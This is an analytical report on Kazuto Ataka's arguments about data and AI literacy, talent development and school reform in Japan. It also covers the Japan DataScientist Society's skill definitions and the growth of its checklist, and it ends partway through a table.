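# Kazuto Ataka on talent, data literacy and AI education in Japan

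## Who Ataka is and why he thinks Japan must change how it develops people

Kazuto Ataka (安宅和人) is a Japanese business strategist and professor who works on the use of data and AI in companies and public policy. Since the mid-2010s he has argued, mostly in slide decks for government committees, that Japan educates its people for a disappearing economy. He wants the whole population to learn to reason with data and direct AI, and he wants more of the unconventional people he calls *ijin*. Keio University's *Ataka, Kazuto* lists him as a professor in its Faculty of Environment and Information Studies. CCBT's *Ataka Kazuto*, a profile that the arts centre Civic Creative Base Tokyo updated in July 2026, adds that he is senior strategist at LINE Yahoo (LY Corporation) and chairs the committee that defines data scientists' skills for the Japan DataScientist Society, a professional association.

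Ataka started out as a life scientist. According to the biographical note in *生命に学び，人に寄り添うAI* (Ataka and Yano, 2016), a dialogue with the Hitachi researcher Kazuo Yano, he took a master's degree in biochemistry at the University of Tokyo and joined the consultancy McKinsey. After four and a half years he left for Yale, where he completed a doctorate in neuroscience in 2001. He returned to McKinsey that winter, worked on brands and new products, and moved to Yahoo Japan in 2008, becoming its chief strategy officer in 2012. According to his biography from Japan's education ministry (MEXT, 2023), he began teaching at Keio in 2016, became a professor there in autumn 2018, and moved in 2022 to Z Holdings, then Yahoo Japan's parent company. His employer's present name, LY Corporation, follows from the 2023 integration of LINE and Yahoo Japan, which the company's *CEO Message* mentions.

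His best-known statement of the argument is the book *Shin Nihon* ("New Japan", 2020), but he made most of it earlier. He had already used the title for a slide deck on Japan's revival and the development of its people, *“シン・ニホン” AI×データ時代における日本の再生と人材育成* (Ataka, 2017). There he borrows a line from the film *Shin Godzilla*, to the effect that the country rose by tearing down and rebuilding and can do so again.

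Three public bodies come up repeatedly in this report. MEXT sets the national curriculum standards for schools and funds the national universities. The economy ministry, METI, makes industrial policy and runs councils where executives and academics advise it. Ataka presented his 2016 and 2017 decks to one of these councils. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) works under METI, surveys the IT workforce and runs the national examinations for IT engineers. Ataka knows this system from the inside and is partly responsible for it. In *これからの人材育成を考える* (Ataka, 2023), a deck on developing people that he presented to MEXT's curriculum panel, he lists more than a dozen public roles, including vice-chair of the panel on accrediting university courses in mathematics, data science and AI, and membership of a council on national AI strategy.

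### The diagnosis of 2015

Ataka (2015), in *Expectations for Academia towards the Data-driven Society*, argued that big data, fast-growing computing capacity and advances in data science amount to a second industrial revolution, which will free people from tedious number work. To survive it, an advanced economy needs data that it can combine across devices and applications, huge computing capacity, and information-technology talent that is world-class in quality and quantity. Ataka judged that Japan hardly led in any of these and was weakest in its supply of talent. He looked to higher education to provide that talent because only it can produce such people on a large scale.

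Two years later he tried to show the weakness in each. On data, Ataka set the monthly users of Yahoo Japan, Rakuten, LINE and Mixi beside those of the foreign "data giants", and complained of protective rules around car sharing, room sharing and payments between individuals. On computing, he marked a gap of five to ten times between Japanese and American industrial electricity costs, and added that nearly all big-data technology came from abroad. (Yahoo Japan, his employer, stood to gain from cheaper power and looser rules. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it is worth knowing.)

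People get much more of his attention. Ataka (2016), in *これから求められる人材について*, a deck on the kinds of people Japan will need, found serious trouble in every group:

- New graduates lacked what he calls basic survival skills: solving a problem, handling numbers, analysing, programming.
- Scientists and specialists in fields such as machine learning barely existed, and few of those who did cared about practical use.
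- Engineers mostly wrote code to other people's specifications. Few could carry a system from the laboratory into live operation.
- Middle and senior managers did not grasp the scale of the change, and had nowhere to go to renew their skills.

In the 2017 version, Ataka describes the graduates more concretely. He says they take averages at face value, have no notion of sampling or statistical significance, and cannot tell analysis from lining up figures. He concluded that young Japanese have to compete without the skills they should have.

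Ataka's headcounts were already old when he used them. His international comparison of IT engineers comes from a 2009 IPA survey, and his figures for graduates trained in data analysis are for 2008. He has no measurements to support his remarks about each group, and for most of them he cites his own seminar talk of May 2015. These remarks are best read as the testimony of an executive who needed such people and could not find them. They are some evidence of a shortage, but they cannot show how large it was or whether it has since shrunk.

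The complaint is still current in official circles. In *ＡＩの社会実装を前提とした人材力の強化に向けて*, a paper for the government's economic council, Tsutsui, Nagahama and colleagues (2026) argue that Japanese education concentrates on memorising right answers and on calculation, where AI is strong, and that this mismatch holds the country back.

### Three phases, and who each one needs

Ataka argues that Japan has not already lost, so retraining people is still worthwhile. He bases this on a theory of stages modelled on the industrial revolution. From about 1750, people learned to use new energy and new machines. From about 1900, they developed advanced applications such as cars and household appliances. From about 1960, they built whole systems from these, such as high-speed rail and commercial aviation. Japan missed the first stage entirely but joined at the second, with Toyota and Sony, and did very well.

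He expects data and AI to follow the same pattern. In the first phase, data and AI spread through most industries, and the scarce people are *data professionals*, who can build and run the systems. In the second, ordinary people and businesses start using the technology, and demand shifts to people who know another field well and can apply AI in it. The third phase joins these services into larger ecosystems, and building those takes a different talent from running any one part. By 2017 Ataka conceded that Japan had lost the first phase badly, but he thought the real contest was in the second and third.

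Ataka has changed his dates for the phases several times. In January 2016 he put the second phase after 2020 and the third around 2030. A year later he gave 2025 and 2035 instead, each with a question mark. In December 2021 he marked the second phase as the present. In March 2023 he did so again, but added a question mark, and put the third between 2030 and 2035. These changes hardly affect his policy advice, which depends on the order of the phases.

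The analogy carries more weight than it can bear, I think any historian would object, since it rests on one precedent.

The winners of the first wave did not lose their lead to latecomers either. When Ataka ranked the world's most valuable companies in 2023, firms that had built platforms on data and AI filled most of the top places. His account of people's work holds up better. In the same deck, he predicted that most occupations will turn into data work done by people who know their own field. By then, ChatGPT, which passed a million users within six days of its release, had made the second phase easy to picture.

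### Who competes with whom

Ataka thinks the contest over AI is between two groups of people, not between humans and machines as much public worry assumes. On a slide he has reused since 2017, he sets people who learn only from their own experience and that of those around them against people who use AI and computing power to learn from all the data they can get, and then apply the results.

In the 2016 dialogue between Ataka and Yano, Yano says the real opponent is other people with a better way of learning, and adds that nobody races a car on foot or tries to know more than a search engine. Ataka agrees, but his own emphasis is slightly different. He warns against the fashion for data science because most business decisions need little of it. They need someone to define the question, collect clean data and compare like with like. That is an argument for teaching the basics to very many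 people, and it explains why he never asks only for more specialists.

The slide gives no evidence for the claim, which serves to frame the problem as one of training workers rather than protecting their jobs. The claim also assumes that the human user still has something to add. Ataka was confident of this in 2016. He cited the well-known estimate that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk, then listed eight things that AI based on machine learning could not do, including coping with few examples, exercising common sense, posing questions and moving people to act. He concluded that most jobs would not disappear so easily.

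Some of that list is out of date, since language models now work from a handful of examples and handle a good deal of common-sense judgement. Ataka noticed this early, and by March 2023 he was telling the curriculum panel that machines already beat most people at simply producing answers, and that people would have to study frighteningly hard or end up doing whatever the machine told them. He still kept the contest slide. The slide is consistent with his warning only if study keeps people able to judge and correct what AI produces, which he asserts but does not show.

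### The split between humanities and science

Upper secondary school in Japan lasts three years, from about age 15 to 18, and during that time most academic schools divide their pupils into a humanities track (*bunkei*) and a science track (*rikei*). The choice depends on university entrance examinations, since applicants usually apply to a particular faculty and prepare the subjects it tests. A pupil who picks the humanities at 16 may therefore never study serious mathematics again, even if they go on to run a ministry or a bank.

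In *“シン・ニホン” 人類サバイバル時代における日本の再生と人材育成*, a deck for the government's Council for the Creation of Future Education, Ataka (2021) claims that more than half of pupils stop studying mathematics and science in the second year of high school. He cites only his own analysis for the figure.

Ataka bases his objection on four things he thinks an educated person now needs: command of the mother tongue, command of a world language, the ability to solve problems, and data and AI literacy. He gives typical humanities students very high marks in the world language but a failing grade in data and AI. He gives typical science students a pass in data and AI but a weak to failing grade in the world language, which cuts them off from the latest research and from colleagues abroad. Neither track provides a complete education, so pushing more pupils into science would not be enough. These grades are Ataka's impressions,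 not test results, but his objection to the system's structure doesn't depend on them, because a system that lets people drop mathematics at 16 cannot also give everyone the linear algebra, calculus and statistics he thinks AI requires.

### Three layers of talent

Ataka's programme divides people into a literate public, specialists and leaders, and adds two groups already in the workforce, engineers and middle managers. This is why he calls the first version "three layers plus two". The two versions below are almost six years apart.

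| Group | January 2016 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Literate public | School lessons that go beyond using the internet, such as making apps | From primary school to university: languages, problem solving and basic data and AI skills, with some mathematics, science and design compulsory on every track |
| Specialists | More science and engineering students; data analysis as part of general university education | Experts in data and AI themselves, and experts who use them to remake other fields |
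| Leaders | National projects and more research money | Doctoral students, postdocs and young faculty, free of money worries until they can stand on their own |
| Engineers and middle managers | Retraining | Six months to a year of skill renewal every 10 to 15 years |
| Talent from abroad | Easier rules on study, work and settlement | The same, plus better pay for the young, no hiring bias by age, sex, language or nationality, and help for families |

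In 2016 the layers roughly matched stages of the education system, with a measure attached to each. By 2021 they described people and what those people should be able to do. The compulsory element is the important addition because it directly conflicts with the two-track system.

Ataka gives his most detailed cost figures for the leader layer. He calls Japan the only major country where a doctorate costs the student money, and compares two universities in 2017. Yale paid each doctoral student's tuition of $41,000 and a stipend of $30,250, with nothing to repay. A student at the University of Tokyo faced about ¥3.4 million a year in fees, living costs, books and travel. The national research fellowship paid ¥2.4 million, from which students still had to pay fees, and it barred part-time work. Students without a fellowship or a special scholarship had to take jobs or borrow. The Tokyo figures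 show real hardship, but two universities cannot establish a claim about all major countries, and Yale is among the richest anywhere.

Ataka proposes grants of ¥5 million a year for 15,000 new doctoral students annually, for five years each. With 75,000 students funded at a time, the grants would cost ¥375 billion a year. Part of the money might come from a national endowment he had proposed to METI in 2017, which would hold about ¥10 trillion for at most ten or so research universities. He wanted it to earn 7 per cent a year and pay out half of that, with a quarter of the payout going to grants for training people. If the investments did that well, they would provide about ¥88 billion a year for these grants, less than a quarter of the cost. The rest would have to come from the ordinary budget. In 2021 he noted that the government had started on a fund of this size.

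Ataka's case for retraining rests on METI figures he reproduces for investment in training people. Japan's investment fell from 0.42 per cent of GDP in 1995–2000 to 0.23 per cent in 2001–2010, when Germany, France, Italy, Britain and the United States were all above 1.4 per cent. The figures leave out training on the job, which is how Japanese companies have traditionally taught their staff, so they overstate the gap by an unknown amount. But they fit his complaint that a manager of 45 who wants to learn something new has nowhere to go. He proposes the periodic "sabbatical" in the table, which is the least developed part of the plan. His itemised estimate of the reforms' cost covers doctoral grants, schools, universities and researchers' pay, but not sabbaticals.

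## Ijin and the case for STEAM-style education

Ataka uses the word *ijin* (異人), meaning people plainly unlike ordinary ones, for those he expects to invent things with data and AI. The term is separate from his three layers, which describe how much people should know about data and AI. He presented the idea to the education ministry's curriculum panel in March 2023, calling *ijin* the key in a slide heading.

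In ordinary Japanese, *ijin* is an old-fashioned word for a stranger or a foreigner, especially a Westerner in a nineteenth-century port. Most Japanese know it from a children's song about an *ijin* who takes away a girl in red shoes. It also sounds the same as 偉人, a great person. Ataka doesn't explain why he chose the word.

The slide contrasts an "Old Game" with a "New Game" in three ways. Ataka used the same wording in September 2020 and March 2023, but different wording in December 2021.

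| Old Game | New Game, 2020 and 2023 | New Game, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins the races everyone runs, such as qualifying exams and jobs at famous companies | Is extraordinary in several fields that few people aim for | Keeps posing questions that create the future, and acts on them |
| Is an expert in one field, such as science, engineering, law or medicine | Has a dream, and joins several fields to give it form (problem × technology × design) | The same, and can also describe the dream to others |
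| Can do everything alone | Knows a brilliant person to rely on for any topic | The same, with the "charm" to draw those people in |

In his 2020 deck for a panel on regional universities, Ataka credits the *ijin* slide to a figure in *Shin Nihon*, so the contrasts come from the book. In July 2023 he made much the same case to the labour ministry without the slide.

### Who counts as an ijin

A brilliant surgeon does not qualify as an ijin, since medicine is one of Ataka's examples of single-field expertise. His distinction between two types of problem helps explain why. In the first, everybody knows what a good result looks like, such as a healthy patient, and the work is to identify and close the gap. In the second, somebody has to decide what the goal is before work can start. Surgery is nearly all of the first type. A surgeon who decided that islanders should not have to travel for operations,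 and got roboticists, nurses and insurers to make that possible, would qualify.

The examination champion is more clearly not an *ijin*. In the 2021 version, Ataka describes the old winners as people who do well when someone else supplies both the question and the correct answer. A champion can still become an *ijin* later, because the contrast is about what people do with their ability.

A person strong in two unfashionable fields is harder to classify. Suppose somebody is among the country's best on both mosses and medieval bookkeeping. She passes the 2023 test of being extraordinary where few people compete, but she hasn't combined her fields to make anything and may not know whom to ask about other subjects. Ataka never says whether an *ijin* must meet all three descriptions. They seem best read as alternatives, because on the next slide he asks only that such people break through in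 something, however badly they fit any frame. The 2021 wording counts against this reading, because there he remarks that the old kind of specialist could get by without social skills and describes the new kind as charming. A silent obsessive would then belong to the old game under the 2021 wording, even though the same person would count as someone who changes the future under the 2023 wording.

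In that next slide, Ataka also includes a role for all-round high achievers, who run existing society in established companies and the civil service, while the misfits change it. He asks how many misfits Japan can produce but gives no number or ratio, and he doesn't suggest that the country could do without the high achievers.

### The argument for them

Ataka scatters his reasoning over many slides. Put in order, it goes like this:

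1. Machines make quick answers to set questions cheap.
2. Value therefore moves to perceiving, judging and asking.
3. New things come from unusual people, most of them young.
4. The attitudes such people need form before the end of high school.

Few people would now dispute that answers have become easy to get. Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, made the same point to the education ministry in July 2026. *AI時代において重要となる教育とは* (Uenoyama, 2026) argues that having knowledge is becoming relatively less valuable, and that deciding what to achieve and what to ask is becoming more so.

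But having an answer is different from knowing why it is right. Yoshiharu Habu (2026) describes the difference in *ＡＩと未知*, writing as a professional player of shogi, the Japanese form of chess. Nearly all players now use AI, many of them to prepare for games. When an opponent's unforeseen move takes the game outside what they have prepared, even veterans become prone to mistakes. Habu compares this to being put down by helicopter at 1,000 metres on a climb with no idea of the way up. Working through set questions may be how people learn why an answer is right. If so, schools can't drop such work merely because machines do it faster.

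Ataka's case for valuing perception draws heavily on his training as a neuroscientist. He defines intelligence as the ability to connect input to output, and he thinks most of it lies in understanding what something means before making a decision. He argues that people perceive only what they already understand the value of, and that they learn that value from first-hand experience. His best example is Taiichi Ono, the Toyota executive who saw that a car factory could run like a supermarket, with each stage taking parts from the one before only as it needs them.

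Ataka gives machines the tasks of identifying, predicting and executing, and leaves people the rest, which includes sizing up a whole situation, setting a direction, posing questions and inspiring others. The problem with this approach is that the human list shrinks as machines learn to do more, and his earlier lists have already lost some items. Choosing which future to pursue seems most likely to remain a human task, because a machine can propose many futures but somebody still has to prefer one. Preferences are common, though, so others may not pay much for them.

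Ataka also argues from share prices. In April 2017 Tesla overtook General Motors in market value, although it sold only 76,000 cars a year and GM sold nearly ten million. He infers that scale alone no longer creates wealth and that investors pay for a company's expected contribution to the future, but one carmaker's share price is weak evidence for a rule about which people a country needs.

For the claim about youth, Ataka shows a page of inventors, founders and thinkers and concludes that young people carried out almost every innovation. Thomas Edison and Steve Jobs were 21, Akio Morita of Sony and both founders of Google 25, Albert Einstein 26, Alexander Graham Bell 28. Everyone on the page succeeded. To find out whether youth helps, he would have to count the young who tried and failed, and the older people who tried at all, and he counts neither. Even this page has an exception, since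 Masaru Ibuka was 38 when he and Morita founded the company that became Sony. Ono, born in 1912, was in his mid-thirties or older when he remade Toyota's production after the war. (The ages also shift between decks: Konosuke Matsushita founds his electrical company at 22 in the 2020 version and at 24 in 2023.)

It is even harder to test whether innovators start out unusual, because anyone who founds a company like Apple looks unusual afterwards. Ataka has better evidence that young Japanese people still compete for conventional careers. In employer rankings from October 2022, two of the ten companies most popular with Japanese graduate students in science and engineering were under 50 years old. The American engineering students' list had five (SpaceX, Tesla, Apple, Google and Microsoft), not counting recent mergers of old firms. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because NASA,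 Lockheed Martin and Boeing came third to fifth on the American list, and jobs at Google are now as competitive as any.

The weakest step in Ataka's argument is his claim to the curriculum panel that people cannot acquire these abilities and attitudes once they have become "tamed" adults, so everything depends on the years before they leave high school. His source is a talk he gave himself. Elsewhere in the deck he cites research on how early experience affects eyesight. Children treated for congenital cataracts after the age of ten never recover their vision for shapes, and monkeys kept in the dark for their first three to six months never learn to tell a circle from a square. Ataka uses these cases to show that perception grows out of experience. He doesn't say that they show a deadline for curiosity or independence of mind, and they couldn't, since those are not functions of the visual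 system.

From watching many founders, Uenoyama believes that people can't learn most of the skills for starting a company in advance and have to pick them up as they need them. This fits Ataka's view if people form attitudes early and learn skills later. But someone without much drive at 18 may develop it at 30, and Ataka gives no reason to think otherwise.

Even if every step of this argument held, it would not show that schools can produce *ijin*. Matsushita left school at nine and Jobs dropped out of college, so neither owed his success to a reformed curriculum. Ataka often makes the more defensible claim that schools should stop wearing down unusual children. He calls the outliers who fit badly into today's classes the real treasure, and asks schools to make a place for them and watch over them.

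### Future = dream × technology × design

Ataka expresses what *ijin* do as an equation: future = dream × technology × design. In 2020 he explained "future" as products and services, "dream" as a problem, and "design" as the ability to conceive a whole. In December 2021 he said that dreaming means picturing a world one wants and putting into words what the present one lacks, which takes some understanding of how society and the economy work. Technology, he said, covers language as a tool, mathematics and science, data and AI, and deep knowledge of some field.

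Design can mean the look of a thing, the design of a product or service, or the design of a system. To illustrate the last, Ataka describes the funding cycle that sustains a leading American university. An endowment and research grants pay for salaries and laboratories, research leads to start-ups, and successful founders give money back. The national endowment he proposed for Japan is also design in this sense.

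The equation can't be used for calculation because none of its terms has a unit. The multiplication signs only suggest that if any term is zero, the whole product is zero. An excellent laboratory without a goal produces nothing new, and neither does a good idea that nobody can build. The formula leaves out money, which is odd because Ataka's own diagram of system design is largely about it.

This is why he favours STEAM, education that joins science, technology, engineering, the arts (including design) and mathematics. Ataka wants to rebuild the school subject of technology and home economics around making things and services, with practical work in data and AI. In science, pupils would gather data from their surroundings and look for patterns. Teachers would explain what a technique is for, for instance by teaching trigonometry together with waves. He points to the 2015 round of TIMSS, an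 international test, in which Japanese pupils in the second year of lower secondary school scored high in mathematics but were among the least likely to enjoy it. That result supports giving pupils a reason to care about mathematics, though it doesn't show that projects would make them enjoy it more.

### Were the liberal arts really STEAM?

Ataka also defends the idea with history. Ancient and medieval teachers thought seven liberal arts proper for a free person: grammar, rhetoric and logic (the trivium), and arithmetic, geometry, astronomy and music (the quadrivium). He told the 2023 panel that these were essentially STEAM without engineering, which people then classed with the mechanical arts, and that they never included subjects such as classics and history.

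This fits the quadrivium quite well. Arithmetic and geometry are mathematics, astronomy is science, and music can stand for the arts, although medieval students learned it largely as a theory of ratios. It does not fit the trivium, because those three of the seven arts taught people to read, speak and argue, and STEAM has no obvious place for them unless "arts" includes language. The old list also lacks technology and engineering. Classics was not a separate subject, but pupils studied plenty of it because grammar lessons involved reading the poets.

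The history matters less than Ataka seems to think, because his own programme is closer to the seven liberal arts than to STEAM. Of the four things he wants every educated person to have, two are languages and a third is problem solving, which includes framing a question, dividing it up and drawing out what follows. Much of this resembles the medieval trivium. The comparison does show that mathematics was once part of a general education, so the liberal arts can't serve as the model for a humanities track that drops it at 16.

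### What he would change in schools

Ataka begins with Japanese lessons. He complains that they currently train children to read the mood by having them write down their impressions, practise elaborate honorifics and soft phrasing, study classical Japanese and Chinese, and guess what a novelist meant. He would rather have them analyse how a text is built, construct an argument, and state it clearly and forcefully, aloud and in writing.

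This stems from his belief that in Japan *kūki* ("the air"), the unspoken sense of what everyone else thinks, outweighs facts and logic. His strongest example is the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. In June 2013 the health ministry stopped actively recommending it because of reported side effects. Ataka cites later research that found the vaccine highly effective and infection rates among young women rising sharply. The case illustrates the harm a bad public decision can do, but it isn't evidence that school essays led to that decision.

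The plan also fits poorly with his theory of perception. In the same deck, he argues that sensibility is a form of intelligence and that most of the world has not yet been put into words or numbers. Working out what a novelist means, or what a polite phrase conceals, is practice at perceiving what has not been put into words. Soft phrasing could also help someone who needs charm to recruit brilliant people.

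He wants questions to come before answers in every subject. He thinks explaining how knowledge became established matters far more than passing it on, and that adults should admit what they don't know. Habu's experience with shogi leads him to a similar view: he thinks players need to understand the reasoning behind a move for themselves. He adds that people who bring their own questions to AI may learn in half a year what once took five years.

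Ataka would also loosen school life. In a 2021 list of proposals, he wanted to ban compulsory uniforms, military-style drill and any rule that nobody could impose on an adult. He also proposed, in that list and again in 2023, that people with no self of their own (自分がない人) should be unable to go on to high school or beyond, and that this should apply especially to future leaders. He doesn't say who would decide whether a 15-year-old has a self, or how. Cram schools would soon coach students for any such test, and it would shut out late developers, some of whom might be the outliers he wants to protect.

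Finally, he thinks revising the curriculum once in ten years is far too slow. He wants a substantial review at least every three years, led by people who understand where technology is going. But Japanese textbooks take about three years to write, screen and select, so each edition would reach classrooms as the next review began. A better answer than faster revision is to put the ability to learn new skills above skills that soon become outdated, as Tsutsui and colleagues urge schools to do. They want the next curriculum built around pupils' own interests and inquiry. A curriculum with those priorities would need revising less often.

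### Objections

Japan tried a similar reform in 2002, when schools adopted a curriculum known as *yutori* ("room to breathe") that cut content by about 30 per cent and added time for inquiry. International test scores fell soon afterwards, and from 2011 the ministry put content back. The episode is weaker evidence against such reforms than its reputation suggests, because the pupils who sat the 2003 tests had spent most of their schooling under the old curriculum. Unlike *yutori*, Ataka's plan would add mathematics for everyone and take time from dictation and calculation drills, though he never works out whether that would free enough hours.

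Ataka wants AI to accompany each child and individual lessons to replace uniform ones. A more recent criticism of the education ministry's GIGA School programme, which gives every pupil a device and increasingly ties it to AI, is relevant to this idea. In *〈教育DXの盲点〉AIを学校教育に活用するとき､本当に問うべきことが置き去りにされている*, Takehiko Kariya (2026), an emeritus professor at Oxford, doubts that more efficient learning will produce the "ability to learn" that officials want. He thinks Japan is so anxious to catch up that it barely notices how other places are handling the side effects, for instance through the European Union's requirement that large platforms protect children.

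Ataka also criticizes GIGA. He called its state preposterous in the 2023 deck, but his complaint was that two megabits per second for each pupil is far too slow and that children should learn how networks, data and AI work. He partly answers the concern about dependence by arguing that people without broad learning can't spot a machine's mistakes. That gives schools a goal, but Kariya doubts whether children who have AI beside them from the start will reach it.

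The proposed funding is also limited. In 2021 Ataka budgeted ¥15 million for each of 20,000 primary and 10,000 lower secondary schools, a total of ¥450 billion, to cover equipment, software and online lessons. The estimate includes nothing for high schools, which he thinks are the last chance to form attitudes, and no separate sum for retraining teachers, on whom nearly every proposal depends. He reproduces estimates by the economist Masayuki Morikawa in which raising academic achievement to the world's top level adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, more than any other policy listed. Examinations measure that kind of achievement, so his best figure for the value of schooling applies to success under the old model of education.

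## How the Japan DataScientist Society defines a data scientist

Ataka has had more influence on how Japan defines data scientists than on schools, where he can only make proposals. IPA has built the definition from his committee at the Japan DataScientist Society (データサイエンティスト協会) into national skill standards. The Society began in May 2013. By 2025 it had about 120 corporate members and 20,000 individual members, and about 120 volunteers did its committee work, according to a presentation that Ataka's colleagues there prepared for IPA.

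When Ataka's committee published its first checklist of skills in November 2015, it described the problems that had led to the Society's creation. "Data scientist" had become a buzzword that nobody had defined. More and more employers found that the people they hired lacked the skills they expected. For example, a firm that needed its databases repaired could easily hire a statistician, which would disappoint both. Young people who wanted the job didn't know what to learn, and companies weren't sure how to use data scientists or what to pay them.

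Ataka wrote the definition with the committee, which then had 19 members. Its vice-chair was Satoshi Saeki of the advertising company Dentsu, who still held the post ten years later. All 19 worked for companies, among them IBM Japan, the software firm SAS and a Hitachi training business. Two came from Intelligence, a recruitment company that supported using the checklist to match applicants with jobs. Employers, vendors and trainers therefore wrote the definition without any university researchers. That made firms more likely to use it, but also tied it to what companies wanted to hire for at the time.

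### The definition and its three skill sets

In December 2014 the committee defined a data scientist as a professional who uses data science and data engineering to create value from data and answer business problems. "Business" here means any activity useful to society, including work for a hospital or a city office. A "professional" has systematic training, commits to delivering value to a client and earns money for it.

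The committee divided the work into three skill sets. Suppose a supermarket chain throws away too much bread:

- *Business problem solving* is the ability to understand the background to a problem, sort it out and solve it. Somebody has to decide whether the chain wants less waste or more profit, set a target, and agree who will judge whether the project met it.
- *Data science* is the ability to understand and use statistics, AI and related sciences. For the bread, that means forecasting each shop's sales from the weather, the weekday and past sales, and measuring how far off the forecasts are.
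- *Data engineering* is the ability to put data science into a usable form and keep it running. Somebody has to collect the till records from every shop overnight and get the forecast to the bakers before they start.

The committee considers all three essential, although the one that matters most changes as a project goes on.

### The ladder and how to climb it

The committee grades data scientists on four levels, whose Japanese nicknames mostly come from the crafts. The descriptions below follow データサイエンティスト協会's *データサイエンティストのスキルレベル 2021年版* (2021), and the pass marks date from 2015.

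| Level | Stars | What the person can do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant ("apprentice") | ★ | Analyses data under instruction; processes several hundred thousand records | 70% of one-star items |
| Associate ("standing alone") | ★★ | Runs a project with a team of about five; handles tens of millions of records | 60% of two-star items |
| Full ("master carpenter") | ★★★ | Leads several teams and takes on unfamiliar businesses; designs systems for billions of records | 50% of three-star items |
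| Senior ("represents the industry") | ★★★★ | Solves problems that existing methods cannot | None |

Below the lowest level, the committee describes people who have not yet begun. They think instinct and experience are enough to run a business, take "average income" at face value, or believe that AI will solve most problems if somebody just uses it. Ataka had made the same complaint about how graduates treat averages.

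Each skill set is graded separately, so one person can be a full data scientist in engineering and an assistant in business. Anyone above assistant level must also have passed the levels below. Some items are compulsory, and a person who can't do one of them fails that level whatever their total.

The first checklist had 180 data science items: 54 with one star, 68 with two and 58 with three. An assistant needed 70 per cent of the one-star items, or 38. An associate also needed 41 two-star items. A full data scientist, the highest level with a pass mark, needed another 29 with three stars, for a total of 108 items, or 60 per cent of the checklist. The 38 one-star items had to include the compulsory ones, such as explaining the difference between correlation and causation, so somebody who could do the other 53 but not that one would fail.

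The pass mark falls as the work gets harder. The committee gave no reason for this in 2015, but it noted separately that above associate level one person need not have every skill, since people who excel at different things often work as a team. A lower pass mark would suit such specialists.

The weaker point is that people mark themselves. The committee planned a self-assessment on the Society's website, and most items begin with a claim such as "can explain" or "understands", which a confident person will tick more readily than a careful one. A few items in the first version avoided this problem. One required people to calculate the variance and standard deviation of 3, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 8 with a calculator (about 2.9 and 1.7). In データサイエンティスト協会's *データサイエンティスト スキルチェックリスト ver4.00* (2021), the corresponding item is to understand variance, standard deviation, quartiles and percentiles and choose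 between them according to the purpose. That is closer to real work, but harder for people to judge in themselves. The Society has also run an examination since 2021, which partly addresses this weakness.

### From 422 items to 845

The committee revises the checklist every two years. (One of the Society's own timelines puts the first checklist in 2014, but that was the year of the definition.)

| Version | Year | Business | Data science | Data engineering | Total |
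|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2015 | 123 | 180 | 119 | 422 |
| 2 | 2017 | 100 | 228 | 129 | 457 |
| 3 | 2019 | 113 | 271 | 144 | 528 |
| 4 | 2021 | 131 | 282 | 159 | 572 |
| 5 | 2023 | 182 | 309 | 159 | 650 |
| 6 | 2025 | 153, as "value creation" | 354 | 180 | 845, with 158 in two new groups |

Until 2021 most of the growth was technical, as the committee added machine learning, image recognition and the maintenance of AI systems after launch. Generative AI changed this pattern, and between 2021 and 2023 the business list grew by 51 items and the data science list by 27, while the data engineering list did not grow.

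データサイエンティスト協会's *2023年度スキル定義委員会活動報告* (2023), the committee's presentation of version 5, explains why. The committee identified 69 items as skills for using AI and classed 38 of them as business skills. It reasoned that almost anyone can use a chatbot but few people can plan or build a service around one. For illustration only, it supposed that about 5 per cent of people could use conventional data science and more than 90 per cent could use generative AI, but only 1 or 2 per cent could plan or build with either. About half of the 69 items concern using, adapting, building, testing and planning AI systems. The rest cover background knowledge, such as why language models produce false information and what to do where the law on AI is still unclear.

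At that time the committee thought generative AI would speed up parts of the job without changing its essence, but two years later it reorganised the whole checklist.

### What a project needs done

Because a skills checklist covers what a person can do but not what has to happen in a project or in what order, the committee also works with IPA on a task list. They published it in April 2017 as part of ITSS+, IPA's supplement to its skill standards for IT workers. *データサイエンス領域のスキル標準「ITSS+」* (2017), an outline by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government (東京都), gives some of the opening tasks: identifying everyone with a stake in the project, agreeing on its purpose, and deciding how, when and by whom its success will be measured. The last of these appears almost word for word as a two-star business skill in the 2021 checklist, so a manager can use the two documents to work out what kind of person could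 do the task.

In 2023 the committee added a separate list of 82 tasks for projects that use generative AI, since too many of them had no counterpart in the old list. It rewrote that list in November 2025 as 150 tasks in four stages, which form a cycle:

1. *Visioning* (15 tasks) means studying technology and society and reconsidering what the problem is. The supermarket might find that its forecasts are fine and that a rule about keeping shelves full until closing time causes the waste.
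2. *Design* (57 tasks) covers the business case, a prototype, safeguards and the division of work between people and AI. Somebody decides when a baker may overrule the forecast.
3. *Build and operate* (63 tasks) covers data, development, monitoring and teaching staff to use the system.
4. *Apply and evolve* (15 tasks) means measuring the effect, taking the system to other shops and changing rules that get in its way.

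A team can return to an earlier stage because of what it learns at a later one. If the bakers ignore the forecast, making it more accurate won't help, and the team should go back to the design or even to the original question. The older list ran from purpose through analysis to implementation and also included feedback, but the new one covers much more of what happens before anyone touches the data and after the system works.

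### Why "business" became "value creation"

When it presented version 6 in November 2025, Ataka's committee argued that generative AI had turned routine analysis into a commodity. AI could choose a model, prepare its inputs and draw the charts, so a person who could only do those things no longer added enough value. Many companies also had AI projects that never got past the trial stage, or working models that no department used. The committee concluded that the bottleneck was choosing the right problem, changing how people work and spreading the result. It renamed the business skill set to reflect this and defined the data scientist as a leader of that process.

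By 2026 AI agents can carry out most of a routine analysis, from cleaning a table to fitting a model, so the premise holds for the work itself. But IPA's *デジタルスキル標準 DSS-P 分冊版 データサイエンティスト編 ver.2.0* (2026), published in April, still requires a high level of practical skill in statistics and machine learning for one of its two data science roles. The expertise to direct and check such work may still be scarce.

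The committee's own list supports that reading. Its data science group grew from 309 items to 354, and only 16 of those came with a category transferred from business. The group should have shrunk if analysis had lost its value. The committee also claims that people who can lead value creation account for 90 per cent of success in AI projects. It gives no source, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure such a share.

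The idea behind the new name is mostly an old one. The 2014 definition already includes creating value from data, and the committee reprinted it unchanged in 2025. Several years before version 6, Ataka's committee also wrote a guide with IPA whose preface describes wealth as coming from new value created outside existing frameworks. The main change is that the committee has now written 153 items on how to create value.

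### Inside version 6

| Group | Items | One, two and three stars | Compulsory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 33 | 21, 9, 3 | 20 | Sorting data and events into a sensible structure |
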